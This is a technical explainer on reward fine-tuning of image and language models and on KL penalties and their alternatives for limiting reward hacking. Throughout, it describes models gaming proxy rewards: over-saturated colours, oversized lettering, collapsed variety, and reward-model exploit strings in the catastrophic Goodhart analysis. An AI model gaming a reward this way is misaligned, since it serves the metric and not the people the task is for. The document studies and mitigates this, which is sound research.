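# Alternatives to KL regularisation for preventing reward hacking in generative models

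## Reward fine-tuning and how it goes wrong

Reward fine-tuning adjusts a generative model that already produces plausible images or text, called the base model, so that its outputs earn higher scores from a reward function. The reward function is a learned or hand-written proxy for the true reward, meaning what people want, which training cannot measure directly. Because the proxy has errors, optimising it heavily tends to produce outputs that score well but look bad, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual safeguard is regularisation, an extra term in the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

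### From noise to image, and from token to token

Most current image generators are diffusion or flow models. Generation starts with an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture over a few dozen small steps. What a flow model learns is a velocity field, a function v(x, t) that takes a noisy image x at time t and returns the direction and speed at which each of its values should move. Time runs here from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), though some papers run it the other way. In the simplest training scheme, developers blend a real image with noise along a straight line,

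x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · image,

and train the network to predict the difference, image − noise, from the blend alone. The network cannot know which image went into the blend, so it ends up predicting the average difference over all the images that could have.

Sampling then repeats one update,

x_{t+h} = x_t + h · v(x_t, t),

with a small step size h. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, take 50 such steps with one flow model, SiT-XL/2, and 20 with another, FLUX.2-Klein-4B. As h shrinks, the update becomes an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v dt. Nothing in it is random after the start, so the same noise always gives the same picture.

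The same network can also run with fresh noise at every step, which makes the process a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dx = [ v(x, t) + (σ²/2) · ∇log p_t(x) ] dt + σ dB.

Here dB is the added noise, σ sets its size, and p_t is the distribution of noisy images at time t. The gradient term, called the score, moves the sample towards more probable images by just enough to offset the noise. With an exact model and exact integration, the ODE and the SDE give the same distribution of images at every time t and differ only in the paths individual samples take, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains.

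The choice of sampler matters for fine-tuning because reinforcement learning (RL) works by trying variations and making the high-scoring ones more probable. An ODE offers no variation beyond the starting noise, so *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) switches its flow model to an SDE during training. The SDE's added noise also makes each step a draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, whose probability has a simple formula. Diffusion models usually have this form already. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang et al., 2024) describes one as a chain of Gaussian steps, each with a learned mean and a fixed variance.

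A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the token probabilities, so anyone with access to the model can calculate it exactly. Deng and colleagues point out that this calculation is intractable for a diffusion model's finished image, because every noisy path that could have led to the image contributes to its probability. A few image generators, such as Janus-Pro, also produce images token by token.

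### Learned rewards

No formula measures how good a picture is, so developers train scorers on human choices. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank images that different models had made from the same prompt. This gave 798,090 pairwise choices over 433,760 images. They built their scorer, HPSv2, by fine-tuning CLIP on these choices. CLIP is a network that maps images and captions to vectors so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. PickScore has a similar design, but its data come from a web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pick-a-Pic*, where people type a prompt, see two images and pick the better one. *ImageReward* (2023) presents a third scorer, trained on 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. The aesthetic score is simpler. It comes from a small network on top of CLIP features that is fitted to people's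 ratings of images and does not take the prompt as input.

Some rewards need no human judgements at all. To reward legible text, Liu and colleagues run optical character recognition (OCR) on the image and compute

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0),

where N_ref is the number of characters the prompt asked for and N_e is the smallest number of single-character edits that would correct what the image shows. A sign that should read "OPEN" and reads "OPFN" earns 0.75. Nothing else about the picture enters the score.

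Learned scorers predict people's preferences fairly well. On a test set of users' choices, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. These figures give half credit when either the prediction or the user's choice was a tie, but not both. Kirstain and colleagues note that the experts did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. People also disagree about which images are better. Wu and colleagues' hired annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

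These figures measure accuracy on images like those in the scorer's own data. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes the point formally. If a scorer minimises its squared error on a finite sample from a distribution, statistical theory bounds its average error over that distribution but not outside it. Fine-tuning moves the model's outputs in whatever direction raises the score, including directions in which the score is mistakenly high.

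Fine-tuning repeatedly generates images for a batch of prompts, scores them, and updates the network's weights to make higher-scoring images more probable. The RL method GRPO does this by comparing each image's score with those of others from the same prompt. DRaFT and ReFL instead pass the gradient of the reward back through the last sampling steps into the weights. In a flow model, both approaches change the velocity field, so the same starting noise leads to a different image.

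### What reward hacking looks like

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, count a proxy reward as hackable if some model that maximises it has a lower expected true reward than the base model. A proxy is not hackable merely because maximising it produces a model that falls short of the best achievable one. A stricter definition also depends on how well the proxy and true reward correlate on the base model's outputs.

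Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score for 250 rounds of training, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. When they used DDPO, an RL method, without a KL penalty, the model came to ignore the prompts and produced much the same image for every animal. The aesthetic scorer never sees the prompt, so the model could raise its score without following it. Their own method, which included a KL penalty, improved aesthetic quality while keeping the animals recognisable. However, the two methods differ in more than the penalty, so the experiment is stronger evidence that reward hacking occurs than that a KL penalty prevents it.

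The OCR reward fails in another way. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on it with GRPO for 600 steps and no penalty, then scored the outputs with measures that had played no part in training:

| Measure | Base model | After OCR training |
|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy (the proxy) | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| HPSv3 (a successor to HPSv2) | 9.70 | 8.11 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 |
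| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 |
| Diversity within a prompt | 21.84 | 18.15 |

The letters became legible, but the pictures around them became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists a related symptom, gigantic text overlays that score well with the recogniser but ruin the scene. Liu and colleagues had earlier run the same task with and without a KL penalty, which gives a cleaner comparison. Without the penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.93, while DeQA, an image-quality score, fell from 4.07 to 3.66. With a well-tuned penalty, accuracy reached 0.92 and DeQA stayed at 4.06, but training took longer.

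Scorers based on human preferences can be exploited in subtler ways. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro on several rewards in turn. An HPS reward led to vivid, over-saturated colours, and an object-detector reward led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward they tried led to distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets. To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with visible artifacts, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. HPS rated the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, ImageReward in 68%, and the aesthetic score in only 42%, which is worse than chance. Training on HPS or the aesthetic score therefore gives a model almost no reward for drawing limbs correctly.

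Whether such a run counts as hacking still depends on the base model. On WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o judges the images, HPS training raised the overall score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.28 to 0.36 and also improved its realism. The same training lowered the overall score of the 7-billion-parameter version, which started higher, from 0.47 to 0.45, and its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Raising the proxy reward does not always worsen other measures. In *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), training on PickScore improved all five measures taken on a separate set of prompts for one image model and four of the five for another, though PickScore itself was one of the five. OCR training had mixed effects on the same measures.

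### KL divergence and the general form of a penalty

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the fine-tuned model p and the base model q, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. In words, draw outputs from the fine-tuned model, ask of each how many times more probable it has become than it was under the base model, and average the logarithms.

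Suppose a base model answers some prompt with a photograph half the time and a painting half the time, and that after fine-tuning it gives photographs 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed, and log 2, or about 0.69, if paintings had vanished altogether. This calculation averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs, as most fine-tuning papers do, and is called the reverse direction. Averaging over the base model's outputs instead gives 0.51 for the 90/10 split, and infinity once paintings are gone. The reverse direction gives a finite penalty for losing a whole style and an infinite one for producing something the base model never produces. The same two-term sum appears in the training of PickScore, where Kirstain and colleagues minimise the divergence between the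 user's actual choice, written as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the two images.

Penalised fine-tuning then maximises

expected reward − β × distance from the base model,

where β is the penalty coefficient. When the distance is the KL divergence, the exact optimum is an exponential tilt, the base distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β). Alternatives to the KL penalty mostly keep this form and put a different distance in it, or let β change over time or from sample to sample.

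### What a penalty can protect, and how to measure it

The phrase "prevents reward hacking" often covers several aims. Uehara and colleagues treat high reward, diverse samples, and closeness to the base model as separate aims. Closeness is partly a means to high reward, since the learned reward is most trustworthy near the data it was trained on. An evaluation of a penalty should measure true reward, diversity, and closeness to the base distribution separately.

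The best evidence on true reward is human judgement, which is expensive, so most papers use held-out reward models, which are scorers that training did not optimise. These models are related to one another. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they may well share blind spots. Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty and saw no loss on their quality measures, but they suspected that the measures overlapped with the reward. A fall in held-out scores is therefore fairly strong evidence of hacking, stronger than a rise is of its absence.

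To measure variety, researchers generate several images from one prompt and compare them in pairs. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using a pretrained network fitted to human judgements of similarity. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images at several scales and is high when they match, so papers often report 1 − MS-SSIM. Higher values of LPIPS and 1 − MS-SSIM mean more variety, although random noise and distortion can also raise them.

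Unlike the previous two measures, coverage and recall compare the fine-tuned model with the base model. Guo and colleagues generate six images per prompt, convert them to CLIP features, and draw a circle around each image with a radius equal to the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of base-model images whose circle contains at least one image from the fine-tuned model. Recall is the share of base-model images that fall inside the circle of at least one image from the fine-tuned model. Low values on both mean that the fine-tuned model no longer produces much of what the base model produced.

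A fine-tuned model can produce varied images that look little like the base model's. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-Klein-4B with ReFL, LPIPS fell only from 0.505 to 0.431, so images from the same prompt still differed considerably. But coverage was 0.047 and recall 0.002, which means the outputs had moved almost entirely to another region of image space. The comparison lacks a coverage figure for a second batch of base-model images, which would show how high coverage can go, but other methods in it reached nearly 0.4.

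Outputs can also lose variety without any drop in quality scores. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on PickScore without a penalty, the aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 6.15 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24, yet the outputs converged on a single style and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. They count this as reward hacking, but mode collapse is the more precise name, because a person viewing the images one at a time might prefer each of them to the base model's output. With a KL penalty, the outputs stayed varied and PickScore was only 0.1 points lower (23.31 against 23.41).

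Clear examples of the opposite pattern, in which variety holds but quality falls, are harder to find. The nearest case comes from He and colleagues, whose method strengthens the training signal for good images that differ from their neighbours. With a reward for correct object counts, colours and positions, the method raised diversity from 21.84 to 24.95, above the base model's level, while the HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 9.27. ImageReward rose in the same run, so any hacking was mild. A severe version is still possible. For example, a model could paint oversized lettering across a hundred different street scenes.

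Matching a reference distribution does not guarantee that people will like the outputs either. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), long the standard measure for image models, compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. When Kirstain and colleagues ranked nine models by FID and by human preference, the correlation was −0.90, so the models that matched the photographs best tended to be the ones people liked least.

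## How the KL penalty works and why it is the default

### The optimum is a reweighted base model

A KL penalty determines in advance which distribution the fine-tuned model should end up with. For a base model q, a reward r and a penalty coefficient β, exactly one distribution p maximises

expected reward − β · KL(p ‖ q),

and it has a simple formula:

p*(x) = q(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ q(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

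This is the exponential tilt. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β · log(p*(x)/q(x)) + β · log Z. If this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the terms in q cancel, leaving

β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest when p = p*. The argument needs Z to be finite, an assumption Tang (2024) lists in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*. Z is finite for any reward with an upper limit.

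Maximising a penalised reward therefore amounts to moving the model towards a fixed target distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this target as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not by itself prevent mode collapse. In the penalised target, outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model, which preserves the variety among them.

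A very large β leaves the base model almost unchanged. Uehara and colleagues show that as β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring output that the base model can produce. Setting β to exactly zero removes that restriction, so the optimum may be something the base model would never generate. For language models, the restriction rules out little in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that these models usually give every token some probability, so a bizarre reply is extremely unlikely but not impossible.

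The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Some papers therefore include the factor of 1/β in the reward r and write the tilt as exp(r).

### A worked example

Suppose a model produces three kinds of output. Ordinary outputs make up 90% of the total and have a reward of 0. Good ones make up 9.9% and have a reward of 1. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, which the proxy scores at 5 although their true reward is −5. For the other two kinds, the proxy is correct. The tilt then gives these results:

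| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 86.3% | 13.2% | 0.5% | 0.158 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 0.208 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 0.767 | −0.359 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 4.686 | −4.624 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward peaks at about 0.107 when β is near 3, is almost back to the base model's level at β = 2, and then falls steeply. The change is abrupt because the tilt multiplies the odds of an exploit against an ordinary output by exp(5/β), which is 12 at β = 2, 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5. Exploits become more common than ordinary outputs once β drops below about 0.74. By β = 0.5 they have made even good outputs rarer than in the base model.

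Developers who track only the proxy reward would see a sevenfold gain at β = 1.

One can sample from the tilt without training by drawing outputs from the base model and keeping each with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). Tang gives the average number of draws per kept sample as the largest value of exp(reward/β)/Z. In the example this is about 11 at β = 2, 113 at β = 1 and 931 at β = 0.5. Fine-tuning moves this computation into training, so afterwards each sample takes a single run of the model.

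### Splitting the penalty into steps

Training needs a penalty that it can compute step by step, as the model builds its output. The KL divergence splits up exactly, because the logarithm turns the product of the step probabilities into a sum:

KL(whole sequence) = Σ over steps of the expected KL(next step, given the steps so far),

where the expectation is over the partial sequences that the fine-tuned model produces. This is the chain rule for KL.

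In a language model each step is a token. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-2 by subtracting

β · log( fine-tuned probability of the reply / base probability of the reply )

from each reply's reward. Averaged over replies, this is β times the KL divergence. A token that the fine-tuned model picks with probability 0.6 and the base model with probability 0.3 contributes β · log 2, or about 0.69β. The reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the reply, while the penalty is spread over its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The "base model" in this setting is typically one that has already had supervised fine-tuning on example replies, according to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025).

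Computing the exact divergence would require summing over every possible reply, so implementations estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common estimators. K1 is the log-ratio above. K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ for each token, where ρ is the base probability divided by the fine-tuned probability. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. Both are correct on average, but their gradients may not be. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding K1 to the training loss and differentiating gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise without penalising divergence.

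GRPO adds K3 to the loss, which gives a real penalty but not the intended one. When the samples come from the current model, the average gradient at each token is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the base model's choices for the next token. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with K1 or K3 in either the reward or the loss. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. It was unstable with K1 in the loss and collapsed with K3 in the reward. Two experiments that both report "a KL penalty" may therefore have applied different penalties.

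The KL gradient can also be computed with or without each token's effect on later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradient of the whole-sequence KL weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones, while the usual token-level version counts only the token itself. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) expresses the sequence-level gradient as the sum of the token-level gradients plus a further term. That term matters when an unremarkable token leads to a continuation to which the base model assigns very low probability.

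### From probabilities to a squared distance

For image models the chain rule leads to a particularly simple penalty, because each noisy sampling step is a Gaussian draw and fine-tuning changes only its mean. For two Gaussians with the same variance s²,

KL = ‖difference between the means‖² / (2s²),

and the answer is the same in both directions.

Fine-tuning adds a control u to the drift, the non-random part of the motion. Over a step of length h, the control shifts the mean by h·u, while the added noise has variance σ²h. The KL for the step is therefore (h·‖u‖)² / (2σ²h), or h·‖u‖²/(2σ²). Adding up the steps and letting h shrink gives

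KL(fine-tuned paths ‖ base paths) = ½ · E ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² / σ(t)² dt,

where E is the average over the fine-tuned model's paths and both models start from the same distribution of noise. Girsanov's theorem makes this rigorous in continuous time. In optimal control theory the right-hand side is known as a quadratic control cost. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, define the control as already divided by σ, so their version of the formula has just ½‖u‖² inside the integral.

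To compute the penalty, one runs the fine-tuned and base networks on the same noisy image, then multiplies the squared length of the difference between their outputs by a weight that depends on the noise level. This calculation doesn't require the probability of any finished image. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, derive the exact weight for each step of DDPM, a standard noisy sampler for diffusion models.

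In the formula, doubling the control quadruples the KL penalty, and so does halving the noise. As the noise goes to zero, the KL penalty for any fixed change goes to infinity, so a squared penalty on a deterministic sampler no longer measures a KL divergence between paths.

### Paths and finished images

The divergence in the Girsanov formula compares entire paths from noise to image, but people only see the final image. When Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageReward in *DPOK*, they wanted to penalise the divergence between the distributions of final images. That divergence is intractable, so they penalised the sum of the per-step divergences, which they proved is never smaller.

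The chain rule explains the gap:

KL(paths) = KL(images) + expected KL(routes to an image, given the image).

The last term is never negative, so a path penalty never underestimates how far the distribution of images has moved. It can overestimate the movement, though, and so discourage harmless changes. Suppose a model draws cats and dogs equally often, and fine-tuning makes it draw dogs from the starting noise that used to give cats, and cats from the noise that used to give dogs. The KL between images would be zero, because the output as a whole would look the same, but the KL between paths could be very large.

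Language models do not have this problem, because the sequence of tokens is itself the final output. Fan and colleagues leave out one term of the exact gradient to save computation, a shortcut also used with language models. As a result, the penalty at each step does not account for how that step changes which noisy images come later.

The gap is zero if fine-tuning changes how often the model generates each image but not the routes that lead to it. Uehara and colleagues prove that the optimal fine-tuned model has this property if training can also adjust the distribution of the starting noise.

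### The bias from the starting noise

Most fine-tuning methods leave the starting distribution alone and always begin with standard Gaussian noise. The optimum under a path penalty is then slightly different from the exponential tilt. For each starting noise x₀, it is

p*(image | x₀) = q(image | x₀) · exp(r(image)/β) / Z(x₀).

Each starting point has its own Z(x₀), so fine-tuning can redistribute probability among the images reachable from that point but cannot make a promising starting point more common. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. If the sampler adds no noise, each starting point leads to only one image, so there is nothing to redistribute and the penalised optimum is the base model.

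The size of the bias depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the output. Suppose that, in the earlier example at β = 1, exploits can come only from 1% of starting noises, which produce them 10% of the time. Exploits still make up 0.1% of the base model's output. The penalised optimum raises their share at those starting points to about 93%, which is 0.93% of all outputs, compared with 11.3% under the exact tilt. The bias makes the model miss the distribution that the theory specifies, but in this case it also limits reward hacking, so the error does not always make results worse for users.

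Uehara and colleagues remove the bias by training a second model to generate the starting noise. The penalty then includes the divergence between the new starting distribution and the old one. Tang shows that the problem can be solved in two steps, first finding the best control for every starting point and then tilting the starting distribution towards points with better prospects.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead make the starting point irrelevant. They call a sampler memoryless if the finished image is statistically independent of the starting noise. In that case Z(x₀) is the same for every x₀, and the optimum is exactly the tilt. For a flow model that blends noise and images along a straight line, the memoryless schedule is

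σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

This is infinite at the start, 98 at t = 0.02, 2 at the midpoint, and about 0.04 at t = 0.98. The heavy early noise removes all trace of the starting point, and the later noise is weak enough for a clean image to form. In *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, Beyler and Bach (2026) explain the schedule in terms of the process a diffusion model learns to reverse, which gradually adds noise to an image until nothing of it remains. The memoryless schedule reverses this process exactly, including how the states at different times depend on each other, so the start and end are as unrelated as in the original process.

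DDPM already follows this schedule in the limit of small steps. Flow models and DDIM, a common diffusion sampler, usually run without noise, so they must switch to the noisy schedule for fine-tuning but can switch back afterwards. Other schedules can also make the final sample independent of the starting point, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that training must use this one for the fine-tuned network to produce the tilt under any choice of sampling noise, including none.

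Under the memoryless schedule, changing the velocity by some amount changes the drift by twice that amount. Substituting this into the Girsanov formula turns the KL penalty for a straight-line flow model into

E ∫ t/(1 − t) · ‖v_fine-tuned − v_base‖² dt.

The weight t/(1 − t) is 0.11 at t = 0.1, 1 at the midpoint and 9 at t = 0.9. The same change in velocity therefore adds about 80 times as much to the KL penalty near the end of generation as near the beginning. This weighting follows from the noise schedule and was not chosen to protect any particular feature of an image.

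### Adjoint matching

A known optimum still leaves the problem of training a network to reach it. The ideal control at each moment points in the direction that most improves the eventual outcome, counting both the reward and the remaining penalty. Finding that direction requires the adjoint, the gradient of the remaining cost with respect to the current noisy image. Adjoint matching, the algorithm of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, estimates it and turns fine-tuning into a regression. Each round of training has four steps:

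1. Generate images with the current model, using the memoryless schedule and storing every intermediate noisy image.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward with respect to each finished image, and divide it by β. The adjoint a at t = 1 is minus this vector.
3. Carry the adjoint backwards through the stored path, using the derivatives of the base model to work out how a small change at an earlier time would have altered the finished image.
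4. Train the fine-tuned network so that its velocity at each stored point comes closer to v_base − (σ²/2)·a.

The target in the loss is the base velocity plus a correction proportional to 1/β, which pulls the model towards the base model without a separate penalty term. The method uses the gradient of the reward, so it works only with differentiable rewards. These include neural scorers such as PickScore but not a count of misread letters.

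The full adjoint also includes terms for how the control changes when the noisy image changes. These terms average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop them and call the result the lean adjoint. This avoids differentiating the control with respect to the image and can reduce noise in training. Before training reaches the optimum, the lean adjoint is not the true gradient of the cost, but they prove that the expected loss still has zero gradient only at the optimal control. In their experiments, the method improved realism, agreement with the prompt and scores from preference models not used in training, while keeping good diversity. Guo and colleagues derive the same kind of regression for other noise schedules, where the guarantee of reaching the tilt does not generally hold.

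### Why KL became the standard choice

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from work on "KL-control" by Natasha Jaques and co-authors, who had used it to fine-tune models of music and dialogue. They gave three reasons for using it. The penalty discourages the model from concentrating on a few outputs, keeps it in the region where the reward model is reliable, and helps keep the text coherent and on topic, since their annotators judged only the style of a continuation. Six years later, Shah and colleagues described KL penalties as ubiquitous in RL for language models.

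Much of the KL penalty's appeal is practical. The optimum has a closed form, so developers know the target of training even if training doesn't reach it. The penalty adds little computation, since it needs only one extra run of the base network on samples that training has already generated. KL is also easy to monitor. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β by up to 2% per update to reach it.

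The chain rule is harder to replace. Tang finds that a general f-divergence, the wider family that includes KL, does not split into a separate penalty for each step. The squared form also helps the optimisation. Han and colleagues prove that, when the reward is known and the penalty coefficients are large enough, the fine-tuning problem for a DDPM has a unique optimal control. They also prove that, under the same conditions, their algorithm converges to it at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

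The only one of these advantages that bears directly on reward hacking is that the penalty keeps outputs where the reward model is reliable. How well it does this depends on β and on how rare exploits are in the base model. In the three-outcome example, the optimum was exact at every β, but at β = 0.5 it put most of its probability on exploits.

### Trust regions limit a different distance

RL methods often include a second constraint, the trust region, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. A trust region limits how far one update can move the model from its previous version, whereas the KL penalty limits how far training as a whole can move it from the base model. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the penalty towards the base model a "trust-region penalty", while *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* describes a variant of the RL algorithm PPO whose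 KL penalty is measured against the model's previous version.

Trust regions exist because RL methods usually generate a batch of samples and then make several updates from it. After the first update, the samples come from an outdated model, and the estimated benefit of further changes is reliable only near that model. Standard PPO handles this by clipping, which stops an output from contributing to further change in the same direction once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a narrow range around 1.

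Small updates can add up to a large distance from the base model. Suppose each update shifts the mean of a Gaussian step by a tenth of its standard deviation, always in the same direction. The KL divergence from the previous version is only 0.005 per update, but after 100 updates the mean has moved by ten standard deviations and the KL from the base model is 50. A trust region would allow all of these updates, whereas a penalty on the KL from the base model would keep growing. At the end of training, when the model stops changing, its distance from the previous version is zero, so a trust region on its own leaves the optimum at maximum proxy reward.

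*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) expresses many fine-tuning methods for image models as special cases of one loss with two separate constraint terms. One term pulls the network's output towards the base model's output plus a correction for reward, and the other pulls it towards the output of the network's previous version. Some methods, including adjoint matching, give the second term a weight of zero.

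A good trust region may still reduce damage. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, argue that clipping suits flow models poorly because the probability ratio of a single sample is a noisy measure of how far the model has moved. In the Gaussian example above, the logarithm of the ratio has an average of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its value mostly reflects chance. They replace the ratio with the exact KL divergence between the old and new Gaussian steps, calculated from network outputs already available during training. Their method blocks an update only if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further. When trained this way, the image model FLUX.1-dev followed complex prompts about as well as it did with clipping-based methods, and lost less image quality.

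## Where the KL penalty falls short

In the three-outcome example, exploits dominated the model's outputs once β fell below about 0.74, even though the base model produced them only once in a thousand outputs. This happened because the logarithm in the KL formula makes the penalty depend only weakly on how rare an output was before fine-tuning, so a high enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for almost any output.

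### Rare outputs cost little

Suppose fine-tuning takes 1% of the probability from everything else the model does, in proportion, and gives it to one output that the base model produces once in a billion samples. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The output has become ten million times more common, yet the change costs less than half as much as the earlier shift from 50% to 90% photographs, which came to 0.37. If the output had started out a thousand times rarer still, the cost would have risen by only 0.07.

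The change increases the KL penalty by 0.151β and the average proxy reward by 1% of the exploit's advantage over the average output, so it improves the objective once that advantage exceeds about 15β. At the exact optimum, the exploit makes up 1% of outputs when its advantage is 16β and half of them when it is 21β.

One reply is that strange outputs are usually far rarer than one in a billion. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that would score highly with Starling 7B-alpha, an open language reward model. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama 2 chat model. Increasing its probability to 1% would add 13.35 nats to the KL divergence but raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

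The KL penalty works against an exploit that consists of a single unlikely string, but exploits in practice are more often features, such as over-saturated colour or oversized lettering, that many different outputs share. The penalty then depends on the combined probability of those outputs under the base model, which may be one in a thousand even if each image is extremely unlikely. The chi-squared divergence penalises such shifts much more heavily because it grows with the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm.

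### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that in some cases a KL penalty gives no protection. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential (formally, if e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0). They first prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε.

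The proof picks a threshold t and raises the combined probability of all rewards above t to c/t, for a constant c. If c = 10 and the base model's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, a threshold of 1,000 turns a one-in-a-billion event into a 1% event. The KL is 0.15 nats and the average reward rises by 15. With a threshold of one million, the average reward also rises by 15, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. If c grows slowly with t, the gain in average reward becomes unlimited while the KL still goes to zero.

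If the tail is instead exponential, so that rewards exceed x with probability e^(−x), moving 1% of the probability above 1,000 raises the average reward by 10 but adds 9.9 nats of KL divergence. Raising the threshold does not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β, so the exponential tilt does not exist. If the true reward V is light-tailed, any distribution with small KL from the base model must have nearly the same average V. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result covers language models, since appending a token is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not require the error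 in the proxy to be independent of the true reward.

With light tails, a KL penalty does help. A small KL then allows only a small rise in the average. If V and X are also independent, the tilt splits into two factors,

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β),

so it reweights V exactly as a correct reward would. Selecting for error uses up some of the KL but does not lower the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, if V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero.

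The assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward V is hard to relax. In one counterexample, V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every value of V, and all the tails are light. Yet outputs with a very high proxy reward have an average true reward near zero, the same as the base model's, because nearly all of them come from the middle range of V, where errors are large.

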